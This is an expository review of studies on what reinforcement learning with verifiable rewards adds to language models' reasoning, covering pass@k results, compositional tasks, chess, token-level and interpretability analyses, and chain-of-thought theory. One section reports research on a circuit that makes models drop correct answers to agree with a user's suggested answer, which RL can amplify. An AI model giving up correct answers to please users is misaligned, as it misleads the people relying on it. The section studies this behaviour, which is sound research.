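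Wen and colleagues reproduced the crossover on ordinary pass@k. On CoT-Pass@K, however, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 all the way to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model can't have been recalling solutions from that data. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, easier tests where the base model produced sound solutions to most problems given enough attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because the model's training problems all had whole-number answers, whereas Minerva has many physics problems with free-form answers.

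This result depends on the judge. A reasoning model may be more willing to accept arguments written in the style of other reasoning models, and base models often write untidy solutions. Wen and colleagues read examples where a model reached the right answer but the judge rejected every argument, and they agreed with the rejections. The findings may also differ because the models were trained differently. Yue and colleagues read solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on fairly easy problems, while Wen and colleagues studied a larger model trained on harder ones.

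Programming offers a cleaner test, because a guess almost never passes a full set of test cases. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, an RLVR model, solved more problems than its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The starting model had already been distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Another RLVR model with the same starting point kept a similar lead, all of it on medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues saw no such lasting lead in the two coding models they tested, one of which had also started from a distilled model. The effect of RLVR on the range of problems a model can solve therefore seems to depend on the training recipe.

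### Problems that the base model misses

A test can't show that training extends a base model's range if the model already solves nearly every problem in it. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built *MATH-Beyond* to avoid this. They started with 53,682 competition problems and removed those that were multiple-choice, referred to pictures, or had answers that were not whole numbers. They then kept problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had failed 16 times and that at least one of two stronger commercial models could answer correctly, which made it unlikely that the official answer was wrong. Finally, they drew 1,024 solutions per problem from each of 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

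At least one model failed on each of 181 problems, and all 11 models classed as base models failed on 41. The problems cover high-school topics, and by GPT-5's estimates, their median difficulty for people was 4 out of 10.

Checking programs can mark correct answers wrong. Some common ones read only the first answer in a solution, so they penalise a model that writes 20 and then corrects it to 25. Others reject "5, 3, 4" when the reference is "3, 4, 5", or ignore a correct answer that lacks the word "Answer:". Without corrections, some of these errors would have looked like limits on the models' reasoning.

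Mayilvahanan and colleagues then gave trained models 1,024 attempts at each problem that their starting models had not solved. Three RLVR versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 5% and 10% of its 115 unsolved problems. Skywork-OR1-7B, whose training used a higher temperature and other measures to keep its solutions varied, solved 21% of 99. Two Qwen3 models that had learned from a stronger model's long solutions solved 59% and 66% of the problems that their base versions missed. The comparison isn't exact, because the models had different starting points and training data. Still, Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that the base models can learn such solutions and that current RLVR fails mainly because the models don't find them during training.

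The smallest gains are hard to interpret. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, in which case the problem would be counted as unsolved. With another 1,024 attempts and no further training, the model would have a 64% chance of solving it. Resampling could therefore explain part of a 5% gain, though it is less likely to explain a 21% gain and very unlikely to explain a 66% gain.

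Cai and colleagues tried to give a model solutions that RLVR fails to find. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 solutions to each training problem from the current model to measure the problem's difficulty. They then fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher model, for problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model being trained could solve. Finally, they ran GRPO on a set of problems chosen to include enough that the model could sometimes solve. They call the method curriculum reinforcement learning, although it includes fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions as well as choosing problems by difficulty.

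Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the curriculum method raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points over the starting models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases across the five models, the starting model never solved the problem. The curriculum method solved 226 of these, but it failed in 38 cases that the starting models had solved.

The gain is large for so few worked solutions. However, the experiment didn't test the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, or the ordering without the teacher, so it can't show which component mattered. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues trusted to judge mathematical arguments, solved only 15% of the MATH500 problems in one attempt here, whereas Yue and colleagues measured 34.5% for the base model Qwen2.5-7B. A reasoning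 model that scores this badly has probably run out of space or written its answers in a form that the checker missed. Training that fixed either fault would raise pass@256 without teaching any mathematics.

The effect of plain RLVR also varied considerably between models, which the averages don't show. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on all three tests (from 12% to 37% on AIME 2025, for example) but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's on all three (from 74% to 55% on MATH500).

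Sampling many attempts is better at showing that a base model could already solve a problem than at showing that it couldn't. One sound solution in 1,024 attempts shows that it could, provided that somebody has read the reasoning. No solutions in 1,024 attempts only rules out success rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, and none in 256 rules out rates above 1.2%. The same limit applies when a trained model seems to have lost the ability to solve a problem. A model that would solve it once in 10,000 attempts has a 97% chance of failing all 256. No number of attempts reveals everything a model can solve, so every claim that training has or hasn't added an ability is relative to the number of attempts.

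### Long solutions from short steps

A model can fail at a long problem because it lacks a method or because it often makes mistakes on steps that it roughly knows. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, calculated how these mistakes compound. If a problem has five independent steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it solves the whole problem 17% of the time. Making each step more reliable is therefore enough for the model to sometimes solve a problem that had looked impossible.

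To test this, Wang and colleagues invented four symbolic systems that no pretraining text could have covered. In one, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base seven, and each expression is a move along a line. FWD(ad) means 3 steps forward and BACK(ef) means 33 steps back, so together they are 30 steps back, or BACK(ec). They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

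Wang and colleagues selected the chains that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts. After training, the models could solve 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was 60%. The success rate on a whole chain correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at several operations they had handled well, while Qwen models lost little. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which counts only the average reward and so allows losses on some problems if gains on others are larger. The same trade-off would explain why Yue and colleagues' curves cross.

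Wang and colleagues describe the result as a new capability, although they accept that RLVR may not have added any knowledge. In their own example, that label depends heavily on k, the number of attempts. A model with a success rate of 0.24% has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but only an 8% chance of failing 1,024 times. The same improvement would usually count as a new ability at k = 128 and as sharpening at k = 1,024. With ten steps instead of five, the starting rate would be about six in a million, too low for any practical number of attempts to find the solution, so the distinction between sharpening and a new ability has no practical meaning for long enough problems.

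However, reliable steps are not always enough. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. The models had to predict the result of applying functions to strings of text, including one function inside another. They argue that combining functions is itself a new skill. Later experiments found that this result holds only under certain conditions.

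*Select and Improve* (2026) used algebra problems in which the answer to each part feeds into the next. When the SFT data included some two-part problems, reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts produced large improvements. When the SFT data included none, the same reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model could solve the parts separately. This result would be expected under GRPO if the model never solved a whole problem, because every answer would then score zero. The paper describes its result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues.

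He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared training on individual steps with training on whole tasks. One task starts with the list 1, 2, 3 and asks the model to insert 4 at position 2, delete position 0, and insert 5 at position 1, counting from zero. The correct result is 2, 5, 4, 3. Training on single insertions and deletions improved those operations but did little for sequences of them, while training on sequences improved both. The difference was greatest on a task that required working through separate branches and then merging their results. All the models could do the individual steps almost perfectly, but the accuracy of the one trained only on steps fell to nearly zero as the problems grew longer.

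This fits with the success of single-step training in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Their models were bad at the individual steps, so there was a lot of room for improvement. In the branching task, the steps were already reliable, and the difficulty was keeping track of intermediate results. *OMEGA* (2025) found something similar in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on two skills separately, models often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

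He and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with SFT on program-generated worked solutions. SFT did well on problems of the lengths it had covered but much worse on longer ones, where reinforcement learning did better. Longer problems don't necessarily have a new structure, though. Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How does RL induce skill composition?*, separate length from structure in Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They represent each solution as a tree, so that (8 − 3) × (6 + 1) has a different shape from ((8 − 3) × 6) + 1. They then track success on each shape during training.

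In experiments with ready-made language models, nobody knows exactly what the base model had seen. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this problem by pretraining a network from scratch on known chains of simple symbol replacements. After reinforcement learning that scored only the final answer, the network solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. The study also tested rejection fine-tuning, which is further next-token training on the network's own correct solutions. This helped at first and then levelled off. Since both methods could learn only from what the network produced, the comparison is some of the best evidence that the reinforcement learning objective adds something that next-token training on successful answers doesn't. However, the pretrained network did occasionally solve the new problems, so the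 new strategies may have developed from those successes.

### Chess from pretraining to reinforcement learning

In July 2026, Shen, Li and colleagues reported a larger study of this kind, using chess, in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. A chess position allows only a few dozen moves, so they could measure how training changed the probability of each one. They could also control all of the models' training data.

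Researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next token in records of human games, where each move takes four tokens. They then used SFT on puzzles, with reasoning made entirely of moves. To create this reasoning, they sampled continuations from a pretrained model and merged those that began with the same moves into a tree. The model learned to write out the branches of the tree and then the correct line of play. Finally, they used GRPO on puzzles with one best move at each turn. The model received a reward of 1 only if it found every move.

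For scores between the extremes, a simple formula described pass@1 after reinforcement learning:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

Here L is the model's prediction loss on human games after pretraining, N is its number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the computation used for reinforcement learning. f(L) is the score at a reference level of 10²⁰ operations, which rises as the loss falls. g(N, T) is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in C. It grew mainly with T and slightly with N. A model that had read more games therefore scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning and improved faster.

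Differences in pretraining still mattered after reinforcement learning. As the models received more reinforcement learning, their ranking followed their pretraining loss more closely, and the magnitude of the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of a fixed budget to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since scores stop at 100%, and Shen and colleagues present it as a local trend.

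Reinforcement learning improved pass@1 throughout. Pass@16 rose in the smallest of the four most closely followed models, mostly near the start. In the larger ones it stayed almost flat and sometimes fell slightly, and additional pretraining often raised it more than the same amount of reinforcement learning. These results agree with those of Yue and colleagues, though lucky guesses are much rarer here because most puzzles require several correct moves.

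The move probabilities explain the flat line. If reinforcement learning only sharpened the earlier policy, each move's new probability would be its old one raised to some power and rescaled, as in the sampling methods that imitate reinforcement learning without training. With a power of 2, moves at 60%, 30% and 10% would go to 78%, 20% and 2%. The most likely move would become more likely, and the moves would always stay in the same order. Shen and colleagues found that this rule fitted the average trend but described individual positions poorly.

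They therefore sorted the changes by what happened to the correct move. On easy puzzles, it was usually among the model's top three moves after SFT, and reinforcement learning made it more likely. On hard puzzles, it was more common for a correct move with a probability below 5% to rise into the top three, but also for the correct move to stay outside the top three while the model's most likely wrong move became even more likely.

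This can raise pass@1 while leaving pass@16 nearly flat. Suppose a model finds the correct move in each of two one-move puzzles 4% of the time, and training raises the rate to 60% on one puzzle but lowers it to 0.5% on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 4% to 30%, while average pass@16 rises only from 48% to 54%. A slightly higher share of puzzles like the second would leave pass@16 unchanged. Average pass@k can therefore stay flat at large k even when the model has improved substantially on some problems and become worse on others.

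"Discovery" may overstate this result, because a move with a probability of 4% would appear about once in 25 attempts, so by the standard of Yue and colleagues the model could already play it. The baseline was also the model after SFT, which had already been trained on puzzles. Even so, reordering the moves is more than sharpening in the strict sense. In a puzzle that needs several such moves, raising the probability of each could produce a complete solution that the earlier model would almost never have found.

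In their written reasoning, models also came to consider better moves for both sides and became more likely to choose the best option they had considered. They looked at more alternatives in each position but hardly any further ahead, and still had trouble finding lines longer than five moves. In a smaller test outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, and applied SFT and reinforcement learning to 14 checkpoints. Later checkpoints again scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster, but the test measured only pass@1, so it doesn't show whether the mixture of discoveries and losses also occurs in mathematics.

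## What reinforcement learning changes inside the model

Pass@k counts the problems a model solves but doesn't identify which changes from training improved its score. To find out, researchers can transfer part of the trained model's behavior, such as a few of its word choices, to the base model and measure how much of the improvement the base model gains.

### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a copy they had trained with GRPO on mathematics problems, without any SFT first. They gave each model 16 attempts at each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

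A further experiment used the base model and the model trained with reinforcement learning together to write solutions. At each step, both models received the same unfinished solution. If both ranked the same token as most likely to come next, the base model sampled the next token as usual. Otherwise, a program inserted the trained model's top choice. The program did this at about 4% of positions, which recovered about 90% of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

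| How the solution was written | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35.00 |
| The same opening, then the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.74 | 36.67 |
| The trained model's top token wherever the models disagree | 18.44 | 43.33 |
| Trained model alone | 19.32 | 40.00 |

The trained model usually opens with "Alright, I have this problem", and every mixed solution also began with "Alright". Starting with that word produced about a third of the improvement, even when the base model wrote everything after it. Always using the base model's most likely token where the two models disagreed brought the total to about half. The rest of the improvement appeared only when the trained model chose the tokens.

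Zhang and colleagues examined the mixed solutions to 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, and found that about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Words such as "Wait" made up less than 3%. The trained model writes "Wait" far more often than the base model, 5.7 times per solution compared with 0.3, and often goes on to check its work. But the word helps only where there is something to check. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, pass@1 fell to 4.48%. When they instead inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, all 282 solutions with six or more insertions were wrong.

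*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly sparse changes in a 32-billion-parameter model. The base and trained models' probabilities were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions with one training recipe, and at more than 98% with a stricter one. Inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's output produced most of the improvement, and inserting a similarly small share of base-model tokens into the trained model's output lowered its performance to the base model's level. Training mostly moved probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model, though the first recipe also overturned some of the base model's high-confidence choices. SFT changed many more positions, so not all fine-tuning produces such sparse changes.

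### What a small share of tokens can carry

The token swaps show that the base model can do most of the writing between the important choices, including much of the algebra and arithmetic. But the share of tokens borrowed from the trained model, about 4%, doesn't measure how much that model learned from training. The mixed solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's own, and about 250 of those tokens were borrowed. Each borrowed token became part of the text that the base model had to continue. Even if each one settled a choice between just two words, 250 such choices could pick out one solution from about 10⁷⁵. The trained model also had the whole solution so far as input when it made each choice.

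The percentage of disagreement is low mainly because most text is predictable. Any competent model can finish a common phrase or copy the second half of an equation. But a 6,000-token solution may depend on ten decisions. If the model gets each one right more often, it can go from almost certain failure to regular success, as with the multi-step problems described earlier, even though its behaviour has changed at only ten positions.

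The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. Among 16 solutions to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the trained model 3.2 and the mixture 9.7. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Choosing one model at random to write each whole solution, in proportions that matched the mixture's pass@1, solved only 61.45%. The better choices therefore don't have to bring the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. However, the mixture's lead over the base model could be due to chance, and the comparison counts attempts without accounting for the computation needed to run two models at every token.

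### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a base model, a sampling method that sharpens it directly should work as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed such a method, called power sampling. It raises the base model's probability for each whole response to a power α and rescales the results:

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

The sum runs over all possible responses. When α is above 1, responses that were already likely become even more likely. Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it sharpens the probability distribution for one token at a time, regardless of what could follow that token.

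Suppose a model begins its answer with "First" 40% of the time and always continues the same way. The other 60% of the time it begins with "Perhaps", followed by one of three equally likely continuations, so each of those complete answers has a probability of 20%. With α = 2, the low-temperature method weights "First" by 0.4² and "Perhaps" by 0.6², so it picks "Perhaps" 69% of the time. Power sampling weights "First" by 0.4² and "Perhaps" by three times 0.2², so it picks "First" 57% of the time, because "First" leads to the most likely complete answer.

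Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate the result by repeated rewriting. The model writes a block of text. A program then picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version. If the model writes its drafts at the ordinary temperature and α is 4, the program always keeps a more likely version and keeps one that is half as likely with probability 1/8. After several rounds, the model moves on to the next block. The method needs no training data and no program to check answers. Karan and Du reported that it nearly matched GRPO on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and beat it on a programming test.

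Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the pass@1 of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points, which was 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling solved 400 of the problems at least once in eight attempts and ordinary sampling solved 408, so power sampling mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On AIME, power sampling brought no consistent gain. The 4-billion-parameter model did no better overall than when it always picked the most likely token, and the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than with ordinary sampling.

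One likely reason is that sharpening helps only if a model's more likely solutions are also more often correct. Qwen3-4B-Base solves 71% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt but only about 10% of AIME problems, where its most likely solution is usually wrong. The sampler also had trouble with long solutions. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that searches for likely text can produce more of it.

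The rewriting procedure may also be at fault. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, point out that it picks positions evenly along the text, whereas sharpening matters mainly at a few uncertain decisions. Most rewrites are therefore wasted, and the sampler may stop long before reaching its target distribution. This makes the AIME results stronger evidence against this sampler than against sharpening in general. Shen and colleagues avoided the problem in their chess experiments by measuring the probability of every move directly, and a simple power rule still described individual positions poorly.

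### Steering a base model

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the first to push the model towards some behaviour, such as checking a result, without changing any weights. If a base model starts checking its work when researchers add a vector, it probably already had the means to do so.

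In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each pair, they sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 types, based on the model's internal activity. For each type, they then trained one steering vector for the base model.

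In the final experiment, the base model writes a solution while the reasoning model processes the same text. Where the two would choose different tokens, a program uses the reasoning model's activity to determine which type of step should come next and adds the matching vector to the base model, which still chooses the token. For the four models trained only with reinforcement learning, this closed about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models, averaged over three mathematics tests, while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For the four models trained by distillation, it closed only 11%.

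Those averages exaggerate the contrast, because the smaller distilled models were much better at mathematics than the smaller RL-trained ones and so left more to recover. The models with 32 billion parameters allow a fairer comparison. All three started from the same base model and reached similar scores on MATH-500:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
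|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. The claim about distillation fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that distillation extended the range of problems a model could solve. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could also mean that their procedure failed to find good vectors for those models.

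The steered model depends heavily on the reasoning model. Its vectors are trained on the reasoning model's next tokens, and a small network trained in the same way sets how strongly they are applied. Choosing the type of step at random cut recovery to 20–28% in the two pairs where the researchers tried it. The experiment therefore shows that a base model can carry out many of the steps with guidance from a trained model. Recovery for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B fell from 94% on grade-school problems to 49% on a set of competition problems. Harder mathematics may need finer guidance than a handful of vectors can give, or steps the base model can't perform.

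### Features that two models share

Steering tests whether a base model can produce a known behaviour. A crosscoder looks for differences without specifying them in advance. It is a dictionary of features that researchers train on the activity of two models reading the same text. The dictionary describes the activity at each token as a combination of a few features, and each feature has a separate effect in each model. To measure how specific a feature is to the trained model, researchers compare the sizes of those effects:

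specificity = size in trained model / (size in base model + size in trained model)

A feature with equal effects in both models scores 0.5. A feature whose effect is three times as large in the trained model scores 0.75, and one found almost only in the trained model scores close to 1.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same base models on the same mathematics dataset, some with SFT and others with reinforcement learning. Most features scored about 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT produced many features above 0.8, which appeared early and stayed, while reinforcement learning produced few. The features most specific to the RL-trained model kept changing between checkpoints until late in training. Some of this difference may come from the training text rather than the objective, since SFT imitates another model's full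 solutions and reinforcement learning uses the model's own.

Shi and colleagues then looked for features behind the RL-trained models' improvement on five question-answering tests outside mathematics. They selected 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B that were more active in the trained model than in its base model on questions that only the trained model had answered correctly. Switching off these features in the trained Qwen3-4B made it fail between 14% and 46% of those questions, depending on the test. Amplifying the same features in its base model made it answer between 21% and 38% of the questions correctly. Shi and colleagues infer that the base model had the knowledge but didn't activate it.

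The features may instead be doing something quite simple. The base version of Qwen3-4B scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, a five-choice test on which random guessing would score 20%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 50.5%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before reinforcement learning and 76.1% after it. The smaller base model probably scored below its ability because it had trouble giving answers in the required form, so the amplified features might have helped it to answer multiple-choice questions at all. The amplification test also used only questions that the base model had failed, so changing its answers could only raise its score.

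A model can also use the same features differently after reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each connection between a model's components contributed to its mathematical solutions. After PPO or GRPO, the contributions were generally larger and more evenly spread, although the pattern varied between settings. Training directly on preference pairs had weaker or inconsistent effects. The researchers mostly compared RL-trained models of about 7 billion parameters with fine-tuned versions, not with base models, so the results concern what reinforcement learning adds to earlier post-training.

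### A circuit for following hints

The clearest case of reuse involves an unwanted behaviour that could easily be blamed on training that rewards agreement. If a user adds "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, many models abandon a correct answer for B. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) traced this behaviour to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In three of five models, resetting eight heads to the activity they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, across four kinds of hint. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

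Gupta and colleagues found evidence that these heads already existed after pretraining. Most base models followed hints in plain text. They seemed not to in chat format only because they rarely answered correctly in that format to begin with. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with hints, a Llama base model followed hints in chat as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Copying some of the heads' original weights back into a post-trained model barely changed its behaviour, so the difference had to lie elsewhere.

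Reinforcement learning can make a model more influenced by suggested answers, partly by changing attention patterns in its middle layers. Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints from before and after the last stage of two training pipelines, in which the models practised on questions with checkable answers. Suggested answers became more influential in 12 of 13 tests, even though this stage rewards correct answers. When the researchers gave each checkpoint the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, this influence moved 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. In one pipeline, the first set of controls failed a rule the researchers had fixed in advance, because some of the random selections of layers included one that the circuit behind this effect uses. Controls that avoided that layer passed.

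The circuit doesn't account for all agreement with users. It played only a modest role when models answered in their own words. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also found that models' responses to a bare "Are you sure?" rely on largely different attention heads from their responses to a stated opinion.

### How much two training runs differ

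Repeating the same training with a different random seed also changes a model's internals, which complicates all these comparisons. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They trained several copies of Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions and recorded which pairs of features, one in a given layer and one in a later layer, were active together. For each model, they kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. The distance between two models is the share of all pairs on their two lists that appear on only one of them.

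After SFT, the models were at a distance of 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model, while repeated SFT runs were 0.034 to 0.038 from each other, so SFT changed the models by more than the variation between runs. After light training with GRPO, the models were 0.034 to 0.039 from the base model and about the same distance from each other. Their accuracy at calling functions improved, but the measurement couldn't distinguish the internal change from the variation between runs.

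GRPO may still have changed the model, because every run could share a change too small for this measure to detect. The researchers also recorded internal activity on general text rather than on the function-calling task where the models had improved. But the result makes it risky to read much into small differences after reinforcement learning. For example, a concentration of connections on a few features looked like an effect of the training but was just as strong in the base model. Chen and colleagues also prove that, under their test, k repeated runs can't reduce the probability of a false alarm below 1/(k + 1), so with four runs it is at least one in five, however large the measured change.

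### Old parts under new control

Venhoff and colleagues say the gains from reinforcement learning come from "learning when to deploy existing capabilities, not from learning new ones". This assumes that knowing when to use a method isn't a capability. But a chess program and a payroll program can run on the same processor instructions and differ only in which instructions run when. A student who knows induction and substitution but can't tell which one a problem calls for is bad at competition mathematics, and learning to choose the right method is a large part of getting better at it.

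Even if a trained model reuses the base model's circuits, its control over them may be new. One way to check is to test how easily the base model can exercise the same control. On AIME, the word "Alright" was enough to produce about a third of the improvement, so some of the control was already available. None of the fixed rules for inserting "Wait" could produce the rest. The base model's uncertainty predicted fairly well where training had changed its choices most, but choosing the right token at those points was harder. The trained model had therefore learned both when to exercise control and which token to choose.

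The methods are also more likely to find reused mechanisms than new ones. Venhoff and colleagues fitted their vectors inside the base model, and Chen and colleagues used a dictionary trained only on the base model, so it had no entries for features that appear later. Gupta and colleagues say that post-training may build circuits other than the one they traced. The largest model in the steering tests had 32 billion parameters, and most of the others had fewer than 10 billion. Nearly all the evidence on reasoning comes from mathematics. Gupta and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model, where the last training stage had no effect on hints, but that stage had changed its weights 45 times less than in the 8-billion-parameter version. Longer reinforcement learning on programming or tool use could change the model more.

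Whether new control amounts to a new ability depends on what it lets the model solve. For Qwen3-4B on AIME, the base model caught up with the trained model by 256 attempts, so the new control made the model more reliable but let it solve few or no additional problems. In the symbol-replacement experiments described earlier, the parts were also old, but the new control seems to have extended the range of problems the network could solve in practice.

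## Writing out reasoning as extra computation

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. Each token goes back into the model as input, so the model can store the result of one step in its own text and build on it in the next. This lets the model work through problems it might not be able to solve if it answered straight away.

### A fixed number of steps per token

A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, all positions in the text simultaneously gather information from earlier positions and process it. A position in layer 5 can use what earlier positions computed in layer 4, but not what they compute in layer 6. The number of layers therefore limits how long a chain of operations can be when each depends on the one before. A longer prompt adds operations that run in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen that chain.

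Each token a model writes lengthens the sequence of computation leading to its answer. The model chooses a token after the last layer, then feeds it into the first layer on the next pass, so every layer can process it. A 40-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can go through about 40,000 layers in sequence before it answers.

Writing out reasoning helps only if the tokens carry intermediate results. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which a model wrote only dots, one for each token needed to solve the problem. It did no better than when it answered directly. The dots are the same whatever the model has worked out so far, so they can't pass an intermediate result to the next step.

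### Five cups and a long list of swaps

Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE, and a model receives a list of swaps: positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 4. A model that writes out the order after each swap produces BACDE, BECDA, BEADC and DEABC. Each line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so the thousandth swap is as easy as the first, provided the model hasn't made a mistake earlier.

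A model that must answer in one pass can't write down the intermediate orders. Counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough, because the sequence matters. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns ABC into BCA, while making the same swaps in the opposite sequence turns it into CAB.

The model could instead combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so combining two rearrangements is a lookup in a 120-by-120 table. A list of 1,024 swaps takes 10 rounds and a list of a million takes 20. Longer lists need more rounds, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so with this method every transformer has some length of list that it can't handle. Mathematicians know a method that needs only a fixed number of rounds for four cups or fewer, but Li and colleagues describe it as widely conjectured that no such method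 exists for five.

A 40-layer model may well have room for 10 rounds, so the limit needn't matter for lists of ordinary length. But the model also has to learn the pairing method during training. Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of five-item rearrangements. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, no better than guessing among five items. Transformers that wrote out the partial results solved the task well.

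Those transformers also received more information in training, which could have explained their success. Li and colleagues therefore trained another group to predict the same partial results without receiving them as input. These transformers couldn't solve the task well either, so success depended on reading the results back. When the task was to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 7, where order doesn't matter, even shallow transformers did well without reading results back, at least on sequences of moderate length.

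### How power grows with the number of steps

Complexity theory makes the comparison general. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input length n grows, and whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n.

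Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can solve:

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory, about log n bits |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can, including the cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
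| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because so few tokens can form only a small number of texts. If each token is a 0 or a 1, ten tokens can form only 1,024 texts. A shallow circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one the transformer would have written. Li and colleagues use this argument to prove that, under their assumptions, a transformer limited to that many steps still can't solve anything outside TC⁰.

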